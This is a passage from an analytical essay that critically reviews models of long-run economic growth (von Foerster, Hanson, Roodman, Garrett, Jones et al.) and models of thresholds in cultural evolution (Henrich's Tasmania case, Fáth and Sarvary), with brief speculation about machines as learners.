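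The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. After publication, the curve came closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Umpleby lists follow-up papers from *Science*, including *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms found that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The population began to fall behind at about that time. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), published on the predicted date, notes that the curve implied more than 25 billion people by 2020, while the United Nations estimated 8.2 billion for 2024.

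The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at about 2.3% a year in 1963, as IBTimes UK reports. The formula's growth rate is roughly one divided by the number of years left, or only about 1.5% in 1963, so the population was still growing faster than the formula predicted. From about 1984 the formula required more than 2.3%, and by 1993 about 3%. Anyone who checked only population size could therefore have called the forecast a success for thirty years after the growth rate began to fall.

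Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960, and the equation did not represent people's decisions about family size. Von Foerster and his colleagues did discuss those decisions, and recommended cutting births to a little over two children per family. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite, so although the curve failed as a forecast, it is hard to say that its author was wrong. The failure matters more for people who seriously use similar curves to make forecasts, because it shows that a relationship can hold for two thousand years and then break down within a few decades.

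The fit also determined the date less precisely than it seemed to. Von Foerster and his colleagues gave a margin of five and a half years either way, but that margin holds only if the equation is right and the estimates differ from it only by chance. *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the curve themselves, points out that a curve with k at 1.17, which reaches infinity around 2100, also fits reasonably well. A hyperbolic curve is nearly flat for most of its length, so a small change in its shape can move the date when it reaches infinity by decades.

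### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) that the world economy has grown through a few distinct modes rather than accelerating continuously. Each mode is a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant interval, and each is much faster than the one before. The figures that follow come from the paper's revision of 3 May 2000. Hanson revised it again that October, and that draft differs substantially.

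Hanson needed a measure of economic output that covered two million years, but statistics on world output cover only the last century or two. He started with a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who had estimated output from population. Most people lived near subsistence for most of history, so total output was roughly the number of people multiplied by what a person needs to survive. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with two newer population estimates based on genetic evidence: about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 points, but his account of growth during the hunting period depends on just those two estimates and the figure for 10,000 BC, when that period was nearly over.

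In the simpler of Hanson's two models, output is a sum of exponentials. Each term has its own doubling time, and a fast-growing term can be too small to notice for thousands of years before it outgrows the others. Hanson found that four terms fitted well, with an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbolic curve had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The exponentials fit better partly because four terms have eight adjustable constants, while a hyperbola has only two or three.

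One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious meaning. Hanson thought it was there only because adding exponentials makes each change of mode too abrupt. He therefore tried a form that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, which combines an old sector x and a new sector y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. If a is very large, the result is close to the size of the bigger sector, so the economy switches suddenly when the new sector overtakes the old one. If a is small, the two sectors depend on each other and the change is gradual. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. The first estimate seems reasonable, since hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour. The second fits the fact that better farming released workers for industry,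 while industry supplied tools for farming.

The CES model needs only three terms, and its average error is 1.7%. It has the same number of adjustable constants as the other model, but its total squared error is 8.5% smaller.

| Mode | Doubling time, sum of exponentials | Largest from | Doubling time, CES | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
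| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the CES model, the world economy would eventually approach a doubling time of 6.3 years, which it has never reached. According to the model, the economy in 2000 was doubling about every fifteen years and was still in the middle of a slow change from farming, so much of what people ordinarily call industry belongs to the old mode. Hanson looked for the new mode among activities that had been growing quickly since before the change. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every fifteen years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He tentatively suggested that the real difference between the modes might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. If so, the industrial revolution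 was also a change in how people passed on their culture.

### A next mode that doubles in weeks

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming it would resemble earlier ones in how much the doubling time shrinks and how much output grows before the change. In the CES model, the doubling time became about 250 times shorter with farming and about 140 times shorter with industry. Hanson also used a much older comparison, the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size every 34 million years, about 150 times more slowly than the hunting economy. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by these three factors gives possible doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks.

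If output doubled every 2.3 weeks, it would grow nearly seven million-fold in a year. In Hanson's illustration, a new growth mode first noticeably affects growth in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. In May 2000 he concluded that the world "will likely" see a dramatic change within a century, to a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. The later draft, as quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, has "could" instead.

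Hanson called the estimate "remarkably precise", but its precision depends on his choice of model. The same method applied to the sum of exponentials gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which earlier change the next one resembles. The average errors of the two models differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, yet their forecast doubling times range from nine days to four years. An economy that doubled every four years would be extraordinary, but people could still follow what was happening in it.

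Hanson's dates for the change were less successful. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode, the sum of exponentials put its end in 1963, 2032 or 2066, and the CES model put it in 1976 or 1996. Three of these five dates had passed when he calculated them. In the CES model, the industrial mode had already lasted more than nine doublings, compared with 8.9 for hunting and 7.6 for farming. The growth of animal brains lasted much longer, about sixteen doublings, and using it instead moves the date to 2072 in the CES model and 2162 in the sum of exponentials. Counting how many times each term doubles while it is the largest gives 2067, 2075 and 2120.

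Hanson also ran a hindcast, fitting both models to data up to 1900 and forecasting growth over the next century. Output rose 37-fold, compared with forecasts of 35-fold from the sum of exponentials and 22-fold from the CES model, which he preferred. The CES model's estimate of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost right, but its date for industry overtaking farming was about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates. The result for the sum of exponentials is impressive, but he chose to use four terms after seeing the twentieth century, which a forecaster in 1900 could not have done.

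By the same reasoning, the next growth mode should already exist as a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest. Hanson mentioned computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years, and noted that some writers expected computers to replace most human labour from the mid-2020s. MacAskill and Moorhouse put growth in the number of AI systems that developers can run at 25-fold a year, which is a doubling about every eleven weeks. But Hanson warned that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down when they meet the limits of the surrounding economy. The number of AI systems could therefore grow very quickly for years without producing a new growth mode.

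### Roodman's equation

The researcher David Roodman returned to continuous acceleration, using a more general equation than von Foerster's:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is world output or population, and s and B are constants. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Von Foerster's equation is a special case in which B is 1/k, or about 1.01. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer also found a value of about 1 for population. His explanation was that more people have more ideas, better techniques feed more people, and those people have more ideas in turn. Some theories of cultural complexity also link population to the supply of ideas.

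Any value of B above 0 leads to infinity in a finite time. The equation has the same form as the research equation when machines supply the research effort, with B in the place of λ − β, so each doubling takes a fixed fraction (1/2^B) of the time the last one took. At B = 0.55, which is Roodman's estimate for world output since 10,000 BC, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. If output is now growing at 3% a year, the next doubling takes about 19 years, the one after it 13 years, then 9, and so on. The intervals add up to about 61 years. In general the time left is

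1 / (B × current growth rate)

At the same 3% growth rate, the model reaches infinity in 33 years if B is 1 and in 333 years if B is 0.1. Lowering B delays the singularity but prevents it only if B reaches zero.

The useful prediction is that growth will speed up considerably before the equation stops applying. Roodman also added random shocks to the equation, because a war or a good invention affects growth for a long time. With these shocks, the model gives a probability for each level of output instead of a single curve, which allows a better hindcast than Hanson's.

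Roodman fitted his model to data from 10,000 BC to 1700 and used it to predict world output in 1820. The model implied only about a one-in-ten chance that output would be as high as it actually was. He took this as a sign that growth may have accelerated in episodes, as Hanson thought, because a smooth trend with random shocks did not easily explain the jump. The result is fairly weak evidence against his model, since one-in-ten events are not very unusual.

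### Garfinkel's critique

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel questioned whether growth was hyperbolic until the twentieth century, with a growth rate roughly proportional to the size of the economy. His main objection was that the data are unreliable. Most estimates of the world's population before modern censuses are guesses, and he noted that even in the 1970s some estimates of China's population at the time differed by 15%. The data are also poor for 1500 to 1800, the period in which a smooth acceleration would look most different from a sudden industrial revolution.

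The models also share much of this data. Hanson reports that Kremer and De Long both used the same historical atlas for population back to 10,000 BC, and that his own series kept those figures. If the atlas is wrong about the Roman Empire or ancient China, the error affects all of these models, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements.

Garfinkel also thought that foraging, farming and industrial societies grew for different reasons. Human evolution may have driven much of the growth among foragers. Farmers grew by clearing land, breeding better crops and acquiring draught animals, while industrial societies have fossil fuels and organised research. He found it hard to believe that an equation with one variable and a few fixed constants could describe all of this. Radiocarbon evidence gave this view some support, since it suggested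 that populations in several regions grew suddenly when intensive farming began. But he was unsure how far to trust it, and he considered a series of growth modes about as plausible as noisy hyperbolic growth.

When Garfinkel fitted the equation to population up to 1700, his estimates of the exponent, B, ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes the value of 1 that Kremer found. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim, because whether growth eventually becomes infinite depends on whether B is above 0, and evidence against 1 does not settle that. Roodman was right on this point. But the early data can establish little, because Garfinkel's range includes both 0, which means exponential growth, and positive values such as 0.4, which lead to a singularity.

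Roodman's other reply was about method. Suppose someone claims that

y = f(t) + e

where f is a curve and e is the difference between the curve and the data. Without further assumptions, every curve fits, because e can be whatever is left over. Roodman's example was that f could be the outline of the Manhattan skyline. A claim becomes testable only when its author describes how the errors should behave. If an S-curve levels off in 1950 while the population continues to rise, for example, every later error has the same sign. Independent errors would hardly ever do that, so the pattern is evidence that the curve is wrong. Kremer checked his errors in this way, though Roodman thought his model failed to account for how shocks accumulate from one decade to the next.

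This criticism applies to Hanson as well as Garfinkel. Hanson reported small average errors but noted that the main ones came from fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years. Points within one fluctuation tend to be wrong in the same direction, so 54 points contain less information than 54 independent measurements would. But a formal error model can't make up for bad data. Roodman conceded that the data are so poor that advanced mathematics may reveal no more than an informal argument would.

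The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued informally that growth accelerated between the start of farming and the start of industry. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate from 10,000 BC to AD 1 would have multiplied it about 13,000-fold. That is far more than any plausible estimate allows, so growth before AD 1 must usually have been slower. The conclusion depends on the population estimate for AD 1. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth before AD 1, which is much more plausible.

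The dispute makes only a limited difference to forecasts of future growth. Roodman pointed out that Hanson could have gone further, because once the economy doubles in days or weeks, another change could follow within days and shorten the doubling time to seconds. Cold Takes concludes that either view makes explosive growth this century plausible, though its case would be somewhat weaker without the smooth acceleration. It also admits that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern. Without a regular pattern, past modes cannot be used to predict when the next one will start or how fast the economy will then grow.

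### The slowdown since 1970

The equation can be tested against the recent past, for which the data are much better. *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (Garrett 2016) shows world output growing at 4 to 5% a year between 1950 and 1970 and at about 3% since 1980. Output more than tripled between 1970 and 2010. With B at 0.55, tripling output should multiply the growth rate by about 1.8, raising it to at least 7% a year, but growth slowed. Random shocks can explain some of the difference, but a slowdown over several decades is evidence against the equation.

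Hanson's CES model has a similar problem. When industry overtakes farming, which the model puts in 2020, its growth rate for the whole economy is the average of the two modes' rates. Farming grows by less than 0.1% a year and industry by about 11%, so the average is about 5.5%. For the decade from 2000 the model gives about 5%, while Garrett puts actual growth at 2.6%. He and Hanson measure output differently, which may explain part of the gap.

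Garrett's own model was designed to predict a slowdown. He describes civilisation as a kind of heat engine, with no explicit role for human decisions. He defines wealth as the sum of all past output, adjusted for inflation, and proposes that the world's energy use is proportional to it. The ratio of energy use to wealth hardly changed between 1970 and 2010. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because wealth defined this way changes slowly, and any two quantities that both grow steadily by 1.9% a year keep a constant ratio.

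The model tracks the rate of return, η (eta), which is this year's output divided by accumulated wealth. Output grows at the rate η plus the proportional rate at which η itself is changing, and that second rate is

−2η + technological change

The first term represents diminishing returns. As η rises, further increases become harder, and if the rate of technological change stays constant, η settles at half that rate. Garrett imagined a forecaster in 1960 who knew only the figures for the 1950s. Those figures imply technological change of 5.1% a year, so η should rise from 1% towards about 2.5%, and output growth should fall to about the same level.

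The hindcast for growth in the decade from 2000 was 2.8% a year, against an actual 2.6%. Garrett graded it with a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the hindcast / error of a simple alternative)

Garrett compared his forecasts with the assumption that the 4% growth of the 1950s would continue. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no better than that assumption scores zero. He reports a score of 91% for the growth of output, though the score calculated from the rounded figures is about 86%. The score for energy use was 96%.

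The score depends heavily on the alternative the hindcast is compared with, which here was easy to beat. The 1950s were a decade of exceptional growth after a world war, and someone who guessed 3% without any model would have scored about 71%. The hindcast also had only one starting date. Garrett took the theory's constants from the 1950s alone, but he already knew how the following fifty years had gone when he developed it.

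In a more detailed check, Garrett estimated technological change directly from energy reserves, the efficiency of extracting materials and how long things last. It averaged 7% a year from 1950 to 1970 but only about 1% afterwards. This raises further doubts about the hindcast, which had assumed a steady 5.1%. Garrett suggests that discoveries take decades to affect the whole economy, so the large oil and gas discoveries after the war could have kept growth steady long after new finds slowed. He thinks this effect has now nearly run out, which would make the coming century harder to forecast than the last fifty years.

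### Additive productivity growth

The strongest recent evidence for slowing growth concerns productivity. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. (This is the economist Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones behind the research equation.) Economists usually assume that productivity A grows by a constant percentage g each year:

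next year's A = A × (1 + g)

Jones and colleagues compared this with additive growth, in which productivity increases by a constant amount b:

next year's A = A + b

Since 1947, American productivity has risen each year by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. This meant a growth rate of 2.5% at first, but only 1.25% after forty years, when productivity had doubled, and 1% after sixty. Economists have spent decades trying to explain why productivity growth slowed, but if productivity rises by a constant amount each year, they should have expected its growth rate to fall.

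The test was much more thorough than the other hindcasts. Jones and colleagues had both models forecast productivity ten years ahead, year after year, using only the figures available at the time. They then compared the probabilities the models had assigned to what actually happened. They initially gave the exponential model 90% of the weight. This hardly changed before the 1970s, but by 2022 almost all the weight had shifted to the additive model. The additive model's forecasts had less than half the average squared error of the exponential model's.

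They had estimated the size of the random shocks from the whole period, which could have let information from later years into the forecasts. Repeating the analysis with only the data available in each year led to the same conclusion. The additive model also had smaller forecast errors in 22 of 23 countries. The paper's text names Ireland as the exception, but its table of errors shows Greece. The 23 results are not independent, because the countries trade with one another and adopt the same technologies.

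Additive growth did not hold throughout history. Jones and colleagues describe roughly straight lines from 1650 to 1830, from 1830 to 1930 and from 1930 to the present, each steeper than the one before. In the United States, the yearly increase more than tripled after the 1930s. Neither model predicted this, and both models' forecasts for the 1950s were too low. The additive model is therefore a good guide to productivity between major changes, but it cannot predict when those changes will happen. The productivity data end in 2022, so they cannot show any effect of AI systems developed since.

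Jones and colleagues suggest that a higher level of productivity does little to speed up its further growth, which corresponds to a β of about 1 in the research equation. Since λ is at most 1 when researchers duplicate some of one another's work, machine research across the whole economy would not produce an intelligence explosion with these values. This assumes that the same relation would hold when machines did the research. The result is also weak evidence about AI research in particular, where estimates of λ/β vary much more widely.

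### Extending the curves to machines

Growth speeds up greatly in all of these histories, whether they describe a hyperbola, a few exponentials or a series of straight lines. Cold Takes uses this to counter the argument that claims of a transformation by AI need exceptionally strong evidence because it would break a pattern of constant growth. This counterargument seems right, because growth has been roughly constant only in the last century or two. Someone in 1700 who expected the growth rate of the farming era to last would have been badly wrong.

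Past changes of economic mode are too few to show how likely another one is. Hanson's CES model has two in about 26 doublings of output. If the chance of a change is the same in every doubling, this record is reasonably compatible with a chance of anywhere from about 2% to 20% per doubling. An economy that doubles every twenty years doubles five times in a century, so the chance of another change in the next hundred years would be between one in ten and two in three. A better curve would not narrow this range much, because the uncertainty comes from having only two events.

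Fitting a model to the past also does not show that machines will cause the next change. Kremer's explanation for acceleration required larger output to support more people, and that link broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Supporters of explosive growth reply that machines could restore it, because a richer economy can build more machine researchers even if its population does not grow. This argument is coherent, and Cold Takes notes that most standard growth models imply explosive growth if machines take over both research and production. But no past economy has had machine researchers, so evidence of how well they would replace people has to come from measurements of present systems rather than from historical data.

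Growth in output is also an imperfect sign of cultural transition. Farming and industry both appear in Hanson's series as changes of mode, but the invention of writing does not. For most of the series, output is little more than population multiplied by a subsistence income, so a new way of teaching or keeping records doesn't raise output unless it eventually helps feed more people. Machines could similarly take over much of the work of producing and teaching knowledge while output kept growing by 3% a year.

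If machines raise productivity growth sharply, the change should be visible in the data fairly soon. Jones and colleagues calculate that, with typical data errors of 1%, it takes about ten years to distinguish exponential growth of 2% a year from a straight line. By the same formula, it would take about two years if growth were 10% a year. More modest growth could remain ambiguous for much longer, which is one reason economists such as William Nordhaus have looked for other indicators. In the United States, the yearly increase in productivity began to rise in the 1930s, but the estimates of Jones and colleagues did not reach their new level until about 1950.

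## Why culture can change suddenly: thresholds in cultural evolution

Curves fitted to the past are little help in predicting when a new growth mode will start, possibly because culture has thresholds. A threshold is a level of some condition, such as the number of people who learn from one another, at which a small further change makes culture behave differently. Long records from one side of a threshold may be almost useless for predicting how culture behaves on the other side.

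### Copying the best of N people

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models how a skill such as making nets or bone tools passes from one generation to the next. In the model, everyone in the new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one, and most end up less skilled. A few end up more skilled through luck, mistakes or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of these.

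Two numbers describe the copying. The first, α (alpha), is how far the most common result falls short of the skill being copied. The second, β (beta), is how widely the results vary. (These are not the α and β of other models, and this β has nothing to do with the research equation.) Henrich assumed that results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values. Its average lies 0.577β above its most common value, so learners fall short by α − 0.577β on average. Among N people whose skills have this distribution, the best person is typically β × ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the best person's lead minus the average loss in copying:

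change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when the right-hand side is zero, which gives the critical number of learners:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α/β is 7, N* is e^6.423, or about 616. A smaller group gradually loses the skill, and a larger one improves it. The table gives the critical number for skills of different difficulty and the change per generation (in units of β) for groups of 4,000 and 1,000 learners.

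| α/β | Critical number of learners | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.87 | +1.48 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

Better copying can have the same effect as more people. If α falls by a tenth, so that the ratio drops from 7 to 6.3, the critical number halves to about 306. A group of 400 that had been losing the skill would then start to improve it without gaining any members. Variation also helps, because when learners make very different mistakes, some of those mistakes are improvements that the next generation can copy.

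The threshold determines the direction of change, but it does not make the change fast. At α/β = 7, a group of 600 loses about 0.026β per generation and a group of 630 gains about 0.023β. Five per cent more people turn decline into growth, but at either rate a total change of one β takes about forty generations. Because N enters through its logarithm, having ten times as many learners always adds 2.3β to the change per generation. This effect is much weaker than in Kremer's explanation of population growth, where ten times as many people have ten times as many ideas.

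Change could be faster if culture also affected the number of learners, N. Henrich's equation keeps N fixed, as most such models do. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* questions this assumption for innovations like agriculture and medicine, which directly change population size. With such feedback, a group just above the threshold would improve its skills, feed more people and move further above it, while a group just below would shrink and lose skills faster. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* uses a different model in which groups combine one another's inventions and some combinations allow the population to grow. In that model, small changes in population have disproportionately large effects on the number of cultural traits.

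### The loss of skills in Tasmania

Henrich developed his model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there and had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these items and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing spears and several kinds of net.

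The Tasmanians' ancestors used some tools that later disappeared. Bone tools go back at least 18,000 years on the island. At the Rocky Cape site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago there were none. Henrich thinks warm clothing disappeared too, since people had probably used some of the bone tools to make it. Meanwhile, stone tools became slightly finer.

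The model predicts this mixture of loss and improvement when N falls. If the pool of learners shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with a ratio of 8 declines, while one with a ratio of 7 keeps improving, but more slowly. Henrich estimated N at about 1,000 for Tasmania, because children had not yet learned the skills and men and women did different work. Excluding older people, who rarely took up new practices, reduced the estimate to 800.

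The model also explains why lost skills did not return. A talented Tasmanian might reinvent a barbed spear, but most people who copied it would make a worse one, and after some generations the design would be lost again. Henrich uses this point to argue against the theory that small populations lose skills purely by chance, for example when the few people who know a technique die without teaching it to anyone. Under that theory, populations should also regain some of the skills they lose.

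Others have argued that the Tasmanians gave up equipment that was not worth the trouble in their climate. Henrich replies with the example of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which is colder and has similar food. People there used bows, sewn clothing, barbed harpoons and fishing nets, and they stayed in contact with larger populations to the north.

The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but nobody had measured α or β for any of these tools. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate them through experiments. Without these estimates, the model cannot predict which skills Tasmania should have lost, and it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever disappeared must have been hard to learn.

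### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) challenged the Tasmanian case on this point in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians certainly stopped making, and that they are easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians still wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and mined ochre, which Vaesen and colleagues consider harder. If they are right, the island lost an easy skill and kept difficult ones, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

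Henrich, Boyd and seven co-authors replied in 2016 with *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They deferred the Tasmanian case to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. They are right about the theory, but their reply leaves its best-known example in doubt.

The dispute also concerns who learns from whom. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies of small-scale societies in which children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where everyone copies a parent, or everyone copies the majority, population size does not affect skill. When learners copy someone at random, population size affects skill only within a certain range.

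Henrich and colleagues answer that people commonly learn from their parents first and then switch to someone better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans. The 2004 paper had already allowed for a mixture. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in average skill becomes

p × [−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

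Change is slower, but the critical number stays the same unless p is zero. But this formula assumes that children lose nothing on average when they copy their parents. If copying a parent is as difficult as copying an expert, only the people who copy the best are likely to surpass the best, and the critical number rises to roughly N*/p. With α/β at 7 and p at one half, it would be about 1,230 instead of 616. There is still a threshold, but its value depends on how people learned, which archaeologists can hardly observe.

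Vaesen and colleagues also point out that a shrinking group doesn't have to adopt simpler tools. Suppose disease kills some members of a group that catches 100 fish a day with nets, and the survivors' poorer skills reduce the catch to 90. The survivors could switch to fishing lines, which are simpler, but they could also practise more, trade for food, or accept the smaller catch because they have fewer people to feed.

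Another objection is that "complex" can mean different things. Henrich's model concerns skills that are hard to copy, while the social scientist Herbert Simon defined something's complexity by how much its parts depend on one another. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population matters much less under Simon's definition. Henrich and colleagues reply that the paper's model reproduces Henrich's result when learners copy the best person, so they think the real disagreement is still about how people learn.

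Comparisons between societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food shortage. Only two supported population size, and both concerned people who produced their own food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports such a result for 40 farming and herding groups, in which larger populations had more tools and more complicated ones. But larger societies also tend to have specialists, who get better by practising one craft, so a correlation between population and tools could arise without Henrich's mechanism.

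Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies measured the wrong population. A census counts the members of one group, but N includes everyone whose skills a learner can observe, and neighbouring foragers often share a great deal. The objection is fair, because the model defined N that way from the start. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because defenders can always answer a study that finds no effect of population by saying that the relevant population was larger.

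Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because the experimenter decides who can see whose work. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger or better-connected groups accumulated more skill, including some that reproduced the Tasmanian loss. A later experiment suggested that a larger population can hold accumulation back. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), who ran the experiment, accept as plausible that their larger populations would have done better if participants had been able to favour prestigious people. On the whole, the evidence supports the claim that more learners help when people can recognise and copy the best of them, but it does not establish that population size caused any particular change in prehistory.

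### A model in which shared culture jumps

In Henrich's model, crossing the threshold reverses a slow trend. Fáth and Sarvary (2005), in *A renormalization group theory of cultural evolution*, used mathematics from physics to build a model in which culture itself changes abruptly. Their model concerns the ideas people use to understand the world and whether people share them.

The agents in the model choose between options in various situations. Each option has D measurable attributes, but an agent can think with only K concepts, where K is smaller than D. A concept combines several attributes into one. In Fáth and Sarvary's chess example, the attributes are the positions of the pieces, and "material advantage" is a concept. Agents adjust their concepts to predict their gain from each option as accurately as possible. They have different preferences, so without contact they arrive at different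 concepts.

In some situations, an agent also benefits from predicting what another agent will do. This is easier if both think in the same terms, so each agent's concepts shift towards those of the others. The strength of this pull, h, represents how important social situations are compared with solitary ones.

Fáth and Sarvary simulated 2,000 agents with ten attributes, ten situations and four concepts each. While h was small, the agents' concepts overlapped no more than they would by chance, even as h rose slightly. At a critical value of h, the agents suddenly came to share one concept, and further increases brought more jumps until they shared all four. Physicists call this kind of change a phase transition, as when gradually cooled water freezes at a particular temperature.

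For a world with many attributes and situations and agents with few concepts, the first jump happens at approximately

h = (D²/K) × (1 + √(X/D)) / 2

where X is the number of situations. Society can therefore cross the line because social life becomes more important or because agents can handle more concepts. Going from four concepts to five lowers the critical value by a fifth. A more complicated world raises it: 10% more attributes, with 10% more situations, raise it by 21%.

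If h falls again after a jump, the agents keep their shared concepts even when h is well below the value at which they first adopted them, an effect called hysteresis. Which concepts they share depends on small accidents at the moment of the jump, so two identical societies could end up with different cultures.

In this simplified model, every agent interacts with every other, and payoffs are weighted sums of attributes. Fáth and Sarvary expect that realistic social networks would produce subcultures, and possibly a different kind of transition. The jump is sudden only relative to h, because the model's steps have no fixed length in years. The agents also come to share concepts, which is different from accumulating knowledge, since a society could agree on its categories while its tools stayed the same.

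### The changes of 50,000 and 10,000 years ago

Fáth and Sarvary suggest that a transition like this might explain the "cultural explosion" of about 50,000 years ago, which they associate with the beginnings of art, music, religion and warfare. They also suggest that another jump accompanied the start of farming about 10,000 years ago. Many earlier explanations of the cultural explosion relied on a genetic mutation or some other sudden improvement in the brain, but in Fáth and Sarvary's model, gradual change in mental ability or social life is enough to cause it.

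However, they did not fit the model to archaeological data, and the record looks less like a single explosion than it once did. According to *The acheulean handaxe*, many signs of modern behaviour appeared sporadically in Africa as early as 70,000 to 90,000 years ago, disappeared between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and later returned. The disappearance is hard to explain with the model, because hysteresis should keep a society that has crossed the threshold from easily slipping back. A large enough fall in social contact could cause a reversal, but showing that this happened would need separate evidence.

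Explanations based on population size face similar difficulties. In 2009, Adam Powell and colleagues used a version of Henrich's model to argue that complex tools and art appeared in different regions once their populations were dense enough. Vaesen and colleagues object that newer genetic estimates put Europe's population at a historic low when complex tools and art appeared there. Henrich and colleagues reply that genetic data don't separate a population's size from how much its groups mix. If so, the data can neither refute the theory nor confirm it.

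### Adding machines as learners

Neither model includes machines, so adding them is an illustration, not a finding. *Cultural Evolution as Distributed Computation* (Gabora, 2013) describes simulated agents that invent actions and copy their neighbours, and proposes building hybrids of human and machine creativity along similar lines. It presents the hybrids as an untested idea and does not propose a threshold for them.

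According to Henrich's equation, a community of 1,000 people with a skill whose ratio α/β is 8 would lose 0.52β of that skill per generation. If 1,000 machines joined them, learning exactly as people do and producing work that people could copy, N would become 2,000 and the loss would turn into a gain of 0.18β. Machines could also help without counting as learners. If they taught well enough to reduce α by an eighth, the original 1,000 people would gain 0.48β per generation.

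With a million learners, the gain would be about 6.4β per generation. The rounds of learning might also be much shorter. A human generation lasts about 25 years, and machines that completed a round every week could go through about 1,300 rounds in that time. Shorter rounds would speed up change more than the increase in N would, because the gain per round grows only with the logarithm of N.

The assumption most likely to fail is that learners are independent. A large N helps because the community can learn from the best of many different attempts. A million copies of one program that all make the same mistake amount to a single attempt, so N would be only about 1,001 and the skill would still decline. If machines instead copied the skill exactly, both α and β would be zero, and the skill would neither decay nor improve.

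*Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* reports that, even among people, a population's effective size can be far below its headcount when many learn from one source. Its measure comes from genetics and differs from Henrich's N, but the finding suggests that a society whose members all consulted the same few AI systems might have less variety to select from than its size implied.

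Human skill could also decline while machine skill rose, because of limits on what people can copy. Henrich's equation uses the same α for all learners, but if the best performer were a machine whose methods people found hard to follow, α would be larger for people than for other machines. Learners also have to identify the best performer. It may be easy to tell that one program runs faster than another, but it might take years to tell whether a new way to farm or raise children is better, even if machines proposed many of them.

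In Fáth and Sarvary's model, machines could lower the critical value by helping people think with more concepts, which might cause a sudden increase in shared culture. They could also raise the critical value by making the world more complicated, or reduce h if people dealt mostly with machines and so had less need to predict one another. As h fell, a society that already shared its concepts might keep them for a long time and then lose them abruptly.

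## Machines that create, pass on and select culture

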